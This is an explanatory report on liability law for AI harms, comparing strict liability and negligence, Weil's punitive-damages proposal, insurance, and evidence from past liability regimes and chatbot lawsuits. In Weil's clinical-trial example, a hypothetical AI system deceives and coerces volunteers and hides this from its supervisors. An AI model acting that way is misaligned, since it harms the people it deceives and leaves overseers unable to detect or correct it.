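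Customers, unlike strangers, can refuse to buy a dangerous product. If they knew how risky each developer's system was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and developers would take care even without liability. But AI customers are unlikely to know more than the average risk, so a developer that makes its system safer cannot charge more for it. Negligence and strict liability both correct this. If customers also underestimate the average risk, however, they will buy too much under negligence, because the price leaves out the harm they will bear themselves. Strict liability includes that harm in the price. Shavell adds an exception for death, since money cannot compensate the person who dies.

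Strict liability adds accident costs to the price of a product. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it could make insurance against injury so much more expensive for potential victims that they end up worse off, even if it makes AI safer. The argument is weaker for a pedestrian who never buys a robot, and strongest for customers who already have cheap health and disability insurance, because they would pay again for similar cover through the product's price.

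Strict liability may also work badly when several firms contribute to one accident. If a statute made a developer and a hospital each pay half of a $100 million loss, the developer would expect to pay $50 million per accident, less than the $60 million needed to make it take care. Under negligence, a developer that was the only careless firm would owe the full $100 million. Under strict liability, the firms could agree by contract which precautions each should take, or a statute could make one of them pay everything, much as German law makes a car's keeper pay.

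### Leaving the manufacturer the remaining loss

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, combine the two rules for accidents involving a manufacturer, an operator who uses the robot and a third-party victim. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. They call this manufacturer residual liability. If both were careless, a legislature can choose how to divide the loss between them without changing the main results.

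Operators and victims then have reason to be careful, because they bear the loss if they are careless. The manufacturer expects to pay for the remaining accidents, so it has reason to invest in safety research. In the model, doubling this research halves the expected harm. Suppose spending $5 million on research leaves $20 million of expected harm, spending $10 million leaves $10 million, and spending $20 million leaves $5 million. The manufacturer's total costs are $25 million, $20 million and $25 million. It therefore spends $10 million, which is also best for society, and no court has to decide how much research was reasonable.

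Careful operators still have no reason to limit how much they use the robots. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to solve this problem by charging for use. If each delivery causes 50 cents of expected harm, the manufacturer can charge the operator 50 cents per trip, and the operator will give up trips worth less than that. Such fees are practical because robots can record their own use. Guerra and colleagues prefer to leave the remaining loss with the manufacturer because operators would find it harder to influence how much research a manufacturer does. Parisi has since extended the idea to other third parties.

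Shavell has proposed a different solution for automated vehicles, in which those responsible are strictly liable but pay the damages to the state. Injurers and victims would then both bear the full cost of an accident, so both would have reason to limit their activity. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would receive no compensation and would have little reason to sue. Their own rule compensates careful victims but gives strangers no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to robots. This drawback seems acceptable, since few people would walk more because they expected damages.

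The rule has a more serious weakness if operators are often careless. In *Benavides*, the driver was looking for his phone when his Tesla crashed. The jury found Tesla partly responsible, but Guerra and colleagues' rule might have left the driver with the whole loss. A manufacturer that pays nothing when its customers are careless has less reason to design for lapses of attention, which are much of the danger in systems that need supervision. The manufacturer also has a strong incentive to collect evidence against its customers, which Guerra and colleagues present as an advantage because it makes operators more careful.

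The model excludes fully autonomous robots, since an operator with no control cannot use them carelessly. For such robots, the rule would amount to strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless.

### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risk

A catastrophe could make even the richest developer judgment-proof, and as Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, further harm costs a company nothing once it is bankrupt. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, society would want the developer to buy the comprehensive safety programme for $200 million. But under either rule, a developer with $20 billion would prefer the advanced programme, which costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance of losing the $20 billion, so its total expected cost is $150 million.

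Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind. He would make developers strictly liable and require them to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. He would also impose punitive damages for what he calls uninsurable risk, the risk of harm so great that no court could enforce compensation for it. Since nobody could collect those damages after the catastrophe, a court would award them after a smaller accident that suggests the system could have caused much greater harm.

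His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. Unable to recruit enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of compensation.

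For cases in which the injuries differ, Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages, S:

**S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)**

N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $2 billion. C_P is the claimant's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E_P measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average E_P across all compensable injuries. The award is higher if preventing the deception would also have made a catastrophe much less likely, and lower if the injury came from an unrelated fault.

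The $2 billion award fully reflects the risk only if the developer had been certain that the smaller accident would happen and lead to a successful lawsuit. If it had seen only a 10% chance of this, it would have expected to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. To make the two equal, the court would have to award $20 billion, which few developers could pay. Weil's formula gives that figure if C_T is the $1 million of compensable harm that the developer could have expected in advance, instead of the $10 million that the participants suffered.

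The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of a tiny probability. If the jury put the risk of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil suggests that experts could test whether a system could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so. He replies to critics that regulators have to estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. But Weil also says that N should reflect only what the developer knew or should have known at the time. The jury could therefore use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate, but not to raise its estimate of their probability.

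American law would also need to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the awards in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional, though in *TXO v Alliance* (1993) it had upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far greater harm. Weil wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, but a statute cannot override a constitutional limit.

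Weil concedes that his plan fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without any smaller accident first. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepted that this was a potential problem and said the formula should therefore give heavy weight to E_P. This may be the most troubling objection, because small accidents are also how everyone else finds out that a system is dangerous.

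His insurance requirement may be more practical. It would affect a developer's decisions before anyone was hurt, because a developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover its system nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself would not be allowed to deploy it. But if insurers keep excluding AI from their policies, the requirement could amount to a ban for all but the richest companies. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has warned that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) tries to answer this argument in *The Case for AI Liability*. Liability without insurance is least likely to deter a small company that can cause a large accident, so exempting such a company from insurance would leave the risk with the public.

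### Open-source developers and business customers

*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn 2026) mentions two drawbacks of strict liability: less open-source AI, and AI companies entering their customers' markets. Both follow from the economics. A developer that publishes a model for free receives little of its value but would pay for all the harm. Suppose publication brings the developer $4 million in publicity and goodwill, and is worth $20 million to the people who use the model. With moderate care, the total cost to society is still $8 million, so publication is worthwhile. Under negligence, the developer gains $1 million and publishes. Under strict liability, it would lose $4 million, so it keeps the model private.

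Strict liability would also affect the wrong publishers most, because a large company would hesitate while a small group with no assets could publish a similar model and ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with every harm from open-source AI. If Meta published a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if Chinese laboratories learned from the model and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm. Weil thinks direct regulation of open-source AI may be necessary.

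A developer that has to pay for whatever a hospital does with its model may prefer to run the diagnostic service itself, to control the risk and keep the revenue. Usage fees like those in Guerra and colleagues' model would reduce this incentive, as would a contract requiring the hospital to reimburse the developer for accidents the hospital caused. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would prevent developers from shifting liability through such contracts, because its drafters think deployers can neither absorb nor insure catastrophic losses. The bill therefore gives developers more reason to enter their customers' markets, but only for uses that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe.

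### When each rule works better

Strict liability gives developers better incentives if they can pay damages, if most victims can win their claims, and if safety depends largely on how much research developers do or how widely they use the system, which courts cannot judge. A well-funded company with thousands of delivery robots meets these conditions. It can pay for ordinary injuries, it collects most of the robots' benefit through its fees, and it knows far better than a judge whether more research or fewer robots would prevent accidents.

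Negligence gives developers better incentives than strict liability if they have limited assets, courts can recognise adequate care, and careless developers usually lose. It is also preferable if other people receive most of the system's benefits. A start-up that adapts a model to read scans may fit this description once doctors and regulators have agreed on how to test such tools. Until then, patients may find carelessness too hard to prove, and strict liability with compulsory insurance would be the better choice, provided the insurer can check the testing.

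Neither rule gives developers enough reason to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt any of them, because a developer will compare the cost of safety with its own assets rather than with the harm. Someone with the power to stop the release, such as an insurer or a regulator, would have to assess the system first.

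## Evidence from past liability rules and the AI market

Economists have tested parts of Shavell's theory in studies of toxic spills, road accidents and medical devices, and in experiments with student volunteers. None of this research is about AI, but some of it helps answer two questions that matter for AI developers: whether strict liability makes firms more careful than negligence does, and whether firms avoid strict liability by moving risky work to companies that cannot pay damages.

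### Toxic spills in American states

American hazardous waste laws offer the closest real-world comparison of strict and fault-based liability. The federal Superfund law makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst sites. Most states passed "mini-Superfund" laws for the remaining sites. Twenty-seven states imposed strict liability in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The others required proof of fault.

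*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used these differences to estimate how strict liability affected the number of people injured in chemical spills between 1987 and 1995, but the estimated effect depended on the method.

| Method | Injuries under strict liability |
|---|---|
| Comparing states with similar industry | More than twice as many |
| Also allowing for permanent differences between states | About 40% more |
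| Allowing for the reasons why states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

Alberini and Austin think strict liability appears to have made spills worse in the first two results because states that had suffered many spills and injuries were more likely to adopt it. For the third estimate, they used each state's past spills, industry, politics and education levels to predict how likely it was to have strict liability in a given year. They then related injuries to this probability instead of to the actual law.

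The correction is sensible, but it works only if the factors that predict the law have no other effect on current injuries. Past spills probably do have such an effect, since a factory that leaked last year may leak again. As a check, Alberini and Austin looked only at states that already had strict liability, and found that injuries fell by about 10% in five years. They consider the two results broadly consistent, but a 10% fall is much smaller than a fall of a half. Strict liability probably reduced injuries, but it is hard to say by how much.

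The results for small firms are more worrying. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with a 1.24% increase in injuries, while the number of larger plants had no association with injuries. In states that required fault, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. This pattern would be expected if large companies facing strict liability had left dangerous work to small ones with few assets to lose.

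Allied Chemical did something similar in 1973, when it subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Both firms illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 and never paid. A court also fined Allied.

Alberini and Austin had no records of which companies had outsourced their work, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect. Their earlier paper, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability. For halogenated solvents, the liability rule made no clear difference.

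An AI company could likewise let a thinly funded start-up run its riskiest agents. A statute making both firms liable would remove much of the reason to do so. The results may also overstate what private lawsuits would achieve, because the state laws mainly made polluters pay for cleanup, and a government agency can pursue a polluter more easily than an injured person can.

### No-fault insurance and road deaths

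From 1971, several American states introduced no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only if their injury or loss exceeds a threshold. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, insurance data from four years between 1977 and 1997 showed that 70% of accident victims in no-fault states could not sue. No-fault therefore reduces liability for careless driving, so if liability makes drivers more careful, traffic deaths should rise under no-fault.

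Early studies disagreed about whether no-fault laws increased road deaths. One found that deaths rose, another repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two others found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, point out that no-fault states had also made insurance compulsory, and that earlier studies had not separated the two changes. Using data from every state for 1970 to 1998, they compared no-fault states with states that only had compulsory insurance. They estimated that no-fault increased road deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the country.

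The effect was stronger where the threshold for suing was higher, which makes a causal explanation more plausible. But when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the years close to each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample. Knowledge at Wharton describes another study that estimated the increase at 5.5% to 9.9%.

Drivers already have a strong reason to be careful, because a crash can kill them. If liability still affects how they drive, it could matter more to AI developers, who rarely get hurt when their systems fail. However, Cohen and Dehejia compared ordinary negligence with a weaker form of it, so their results do not help in choosing between negligence and strict liability.

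Their findings on insurance are more relevant to the proposals for AI. Laws requiring drivers to buy insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Each one-point reduction in that share increased traffic deaths by about 2%, presumably because newly insured drivers had less to lose from an accident. Shavell described this problem, which arises when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. Car insurers do not watch their customers drive, but an AI insurer could test a system before covering it, so compulsory insurance need not make developers careless.

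### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can observe care directly instead of inferring it from accidents. In an early experiment, published by Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter in 1990, people decided over 35 rounds how much to spend on preventing accidents. Under negligence, they kept to the required standard as long as it was not far above the efficient level. Under strict liability, they spent too much at first and too little towards the end. This favours negligence, but the accidents hurt nobody, and the person who caused one only paid a sum to the experimenters.

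*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) added real victims. In each of six sessions, 30 students at the University of Jena earned money by doing sums and could then lose it. A potential injurer started with 40 units and could spend one unit in each round to reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. If an accident happened, another student lost all their money.

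| Rule | Predicted investment in safety | Actual investment in safety |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% |

The percentages are the average share of rounds in which students paid for safety. The difference between strict liability and negligence was not statistically significant. Both rules had less effect than the theory predicts, partly because many students took care even when they owed no damages. Liability mainly changed the behaviour of students who described themselves as selfish.

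Angelova and colleagues also found that students were just as careful when they could not afford to compensate the victim in full. The experiment did not really test the theory of judgment-proof firms, which this result appears to contradict, because every student had at least 35 units, enough to make safety worth buying under either rule. Under strict liability, spending one unit on safety reduces the injurer's expected loss by 4% of what it could lose, so it is worthwhile only for somebody with at least 25 units. Under negligence, a careful injurer owes nothing, so spending the unit saves the full 5% and is worthwhile for anyone with at least 20. The two rules should therefore lead to different behavior only among injurers with between 20 and 25 units.

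Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, examined what happens when injurers often escape liability, as AI developers may when victims cannot prove their claims. In groups of four, each participant chose between a harmless action that earned 6 units and a harmful one that earned between 14 and 22 units but cost each of the others 4 units. The harmful action left the group better off than the harmless one only if it earned more than 18 units.

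When injurers always paid what they owed, strict liability and negligence worked equally well. In another version, the law applied only half the time, so a purely selfish player would have gained by doing harm under either rule. Both rules still improved behaviour. Strict liability prevented more of the wasteful harm, but unlike negligence, it also discouraged harmful actions that would have benefited the group. This supports Ramakrishnan's concern about medical chatbots.

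Students playing for a few euros are a poor substitute for an AI company, because a company that answers to shareholders may respond more to expected damages and less to sympathy for the victim.

### Medical devices and innovation

Companies often warn that liability will slow innovation. In 1993, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found some support for this, but only where liability costs were very high. Among large American manufacturers in the 1980s, those that paid more for liability insurance generally spent more on research, though the relationship reversed at extreme costs. Viscusi and Moore compared different firms in the same period, so they could not rule out that research-intensive firms simply make riskier products.

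The positive relationship may exist because expensive accidents make safer designs more valuable. Similarly, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that patenting of medical devices fell in American states after they limited doctors' liability for malpractice, perhaps because doctors had less reason to pay for devices that prevent injuries.

Their next study found the opposite effect. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after many of its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants, and large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

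Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on firms whose products had not caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. DuPont and the other suppliers of implant materials did not reduce their research on polymers, since implants accounted for little of their business.

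In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped design or make the implant. Patenting recovered about four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but this is not the net cost of liability because they do not subtract any benefit from safer implants.

They think AI and robotics could suffer in the same way, because start-ups often depend on a large supplier. A developer that earns little from hospitals might forbid medical use of its model if one misread scan could lead to a huge claim. But Congress's solution would be harder to justify for AI, because a fault in a diagnostic tool may come from the underlying model, whereas DuPont sold a raw material to the company that designed the implant. Exempting the model's developer would give the firm best able to correct the fault less reason to do so.

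*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading medical device firms by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products in the affected category from both the sued firms and their competitors. The firms did not apply for fewer patents, and the lawsuits seem to have led them to develop safer devices. If AI companies responded the same way, they would release fewer but safer products.

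### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Even if liability makes products safer, its costs may outweigh its benefits. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that this is often true for widely sold products, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators set safety standards, and many victims already have insurance. They found little evidence that liability had made cars or small aircraft safer. They also estimated that for every dollar a victim receives through the American courts, legal expenses come to more than a dollar.

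John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies of particular products could not support such a broad conclusion. They also objected to treating liability only as a means of reducing accidents and paying bills. In their view, people injured by a defective product have a right to hold the manufacturer responsible, and that right has value even if an insurer has paid for their treatment.

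Polinsky and Shavell's argument looks weaker for autonomous AI than for cars. A bad reputation does not deter a developer much if its agents mainly harm strangers, and American regulators do not approve AI agents before release. The argument is stronger for AI in medical devices, because regulators check them and the hospitals that buy them can compare products.

Europe has had much less product liability litigation than the United States. Consultants for the European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Product Liability Directive found 798 claims between 2000 and 2016. About half of the rejected claims failed because of difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage. The true number of claims is certainly higher, because private settlements leave few public records, but 798 is still a small number for a market of about 500 million people. By contrast, Galasso and Luo report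 that product liability made up about 70% of the personal injury cases filed in American federal district courts in 2016.

The Commission concluded that the directive still balanced the interests of consumers and producers, but that concepts such as "product" and "defect" needed to be clarified for digital technology. A low number of claims could mean that manufacturers were careful or that victims thought suing was hopeless, so the number alone cannot establish whether the directive made products safer. The reasons claims were rejected suggest that hopelessness is at least part of the explanation.

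### What insurers will cover

Insurers have to judge the risk of AI now because they lose money if they underestimate it, and many American insurers have chosen to exclude it. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has offered them optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies that protect directors and professionals. A clinic with such a policy would itself have to pay for a chatbot's mistake, and would go bankrupt if it could not.

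Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, usually tied to the system's measured performance. Munich Re has offered such policies since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced one with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. If a customer-service chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly when the policy begins but only 85% later, the policy could pay for losses caused by the decline, including damages owed to customers.

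The insurer tests the system first and can refuse to cover a bad one, but this insurance does not fully match liability law. If a chatbot's accuracy stays at 95% and one of its wrong answers kills somebody, the policy might not pay because the chatbot's performance has not declined. Under strict liability, the firm could still owe full compensation.

The largest AI developers have little insurance compared with the damage that the disasters they worry about could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15% of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay claims.

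Anthropic has warned in a securities filing that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The warning is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic expects to pay large damages, or that it has changed how it builds its agents.

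### Safety changes after lawsuits

The clearest examples of AI companies changing their products after lawsuits concern chatbots used by teenagers.

| Date | Lawsuit or announcement |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's death; the company announces suicide-prevention messages and new protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Two families in Texas sue; days later, Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
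| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces and then releases parental controls for ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots |

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuits mattered. Character.AI published its first changes on the day the Garcia lawsuit became public, so it must have started work on them earlier. By October 2025 the company also faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots and a Senate bill that would ban such chatbots for minors. Bad publicity alone may have been enough to prompt the changes. The changes also all involved visible features that a court could easily assess, so they do not show whether liability leads developers to do more of the alignment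 research that courts cannot assess.

Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026, according to Kahn. The filing makes compensation less certain for anyone the company has not yet paid. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are normally unsecured creditors, so they share what remains after lenders with claims on particular assets have been paid. Liability insurance may provide additional money if it covers the harm.

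The families who settled in January 2026 would probably keep their money if they received it promptly, since a bankruptcy court can usually reclaim only payments made in the 90 days before the filing. Any family still waiting for payment from Character.AI would have to claim it alongside the other creditors. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money was to come from Google.

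Families with newer claims may try to sue Google, which the pause does not ordinarily protect, but they would have to show that Google itself was liable for the chatbot. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to the start-up's shareholders. Under either liability rule, a company can therefore greatly enrich its owners and still have too little money left to compensate the people it injures.

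### The missing comparison of AI developers

No published study appears to compare how careful AI developers are in civil-law and common-law countries. Such a study would be difficult, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. OpenAI released its parental controls to users worldwide, so a lawsuit in California changed the product for families in Germany. If researchers compared ChatGPT in California and Germany, they would find little difference, even if American liability had caused every improvement.

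Researchers would learn more from decisions that firms make separately in each country. An operator of delivery robots, for example, chooses how fast its robots may travel, how many people supervise them remotely, and how many to deploy. Researchers would need these figures, along with the distance travelled, the number and severity of injuries, and the claims paid. Without the distance travelled, they could not tell whether a country with few injuries had careful operators or little robot traffic. Insurers and operators hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it.

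Researchers could use the new European directive to separate the effect of the liability rule from the effect of the legal tradition. Ireland, a common-law country, and Austria, a civil-law country, both have to adopt the directive because they are in the European Union. England, which has common law, and Switzerland, which has civil law, do not have to adopt it, but both have had product liability statutes modelled on the 1985 directive.

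| | New EU rules | Older rules |
|---|---|---|
| Civil law | Austria | Switzerland |
| Common law | Ireland | England |

Suppose the same company runs the same robots in all four countries. If injuries per kilometre fell in Austria and Ireland after the new rules took effect, but not in Switzerland and England, the liability rule would probably be the reason. If its Austrian and Irish operations responded very differently to the same directive, legal tradition might be why, but so might court procedure or the size of awards.

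Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and serious accidents may be too rare to compare for many years. The AI Act also complicates the comparison, because its safety rules apply in Austria and Ireland but not in the other two countries. The delay to some of those rules helps researchers by creating a period in which liability law has changed but much of the safety regulation has not.
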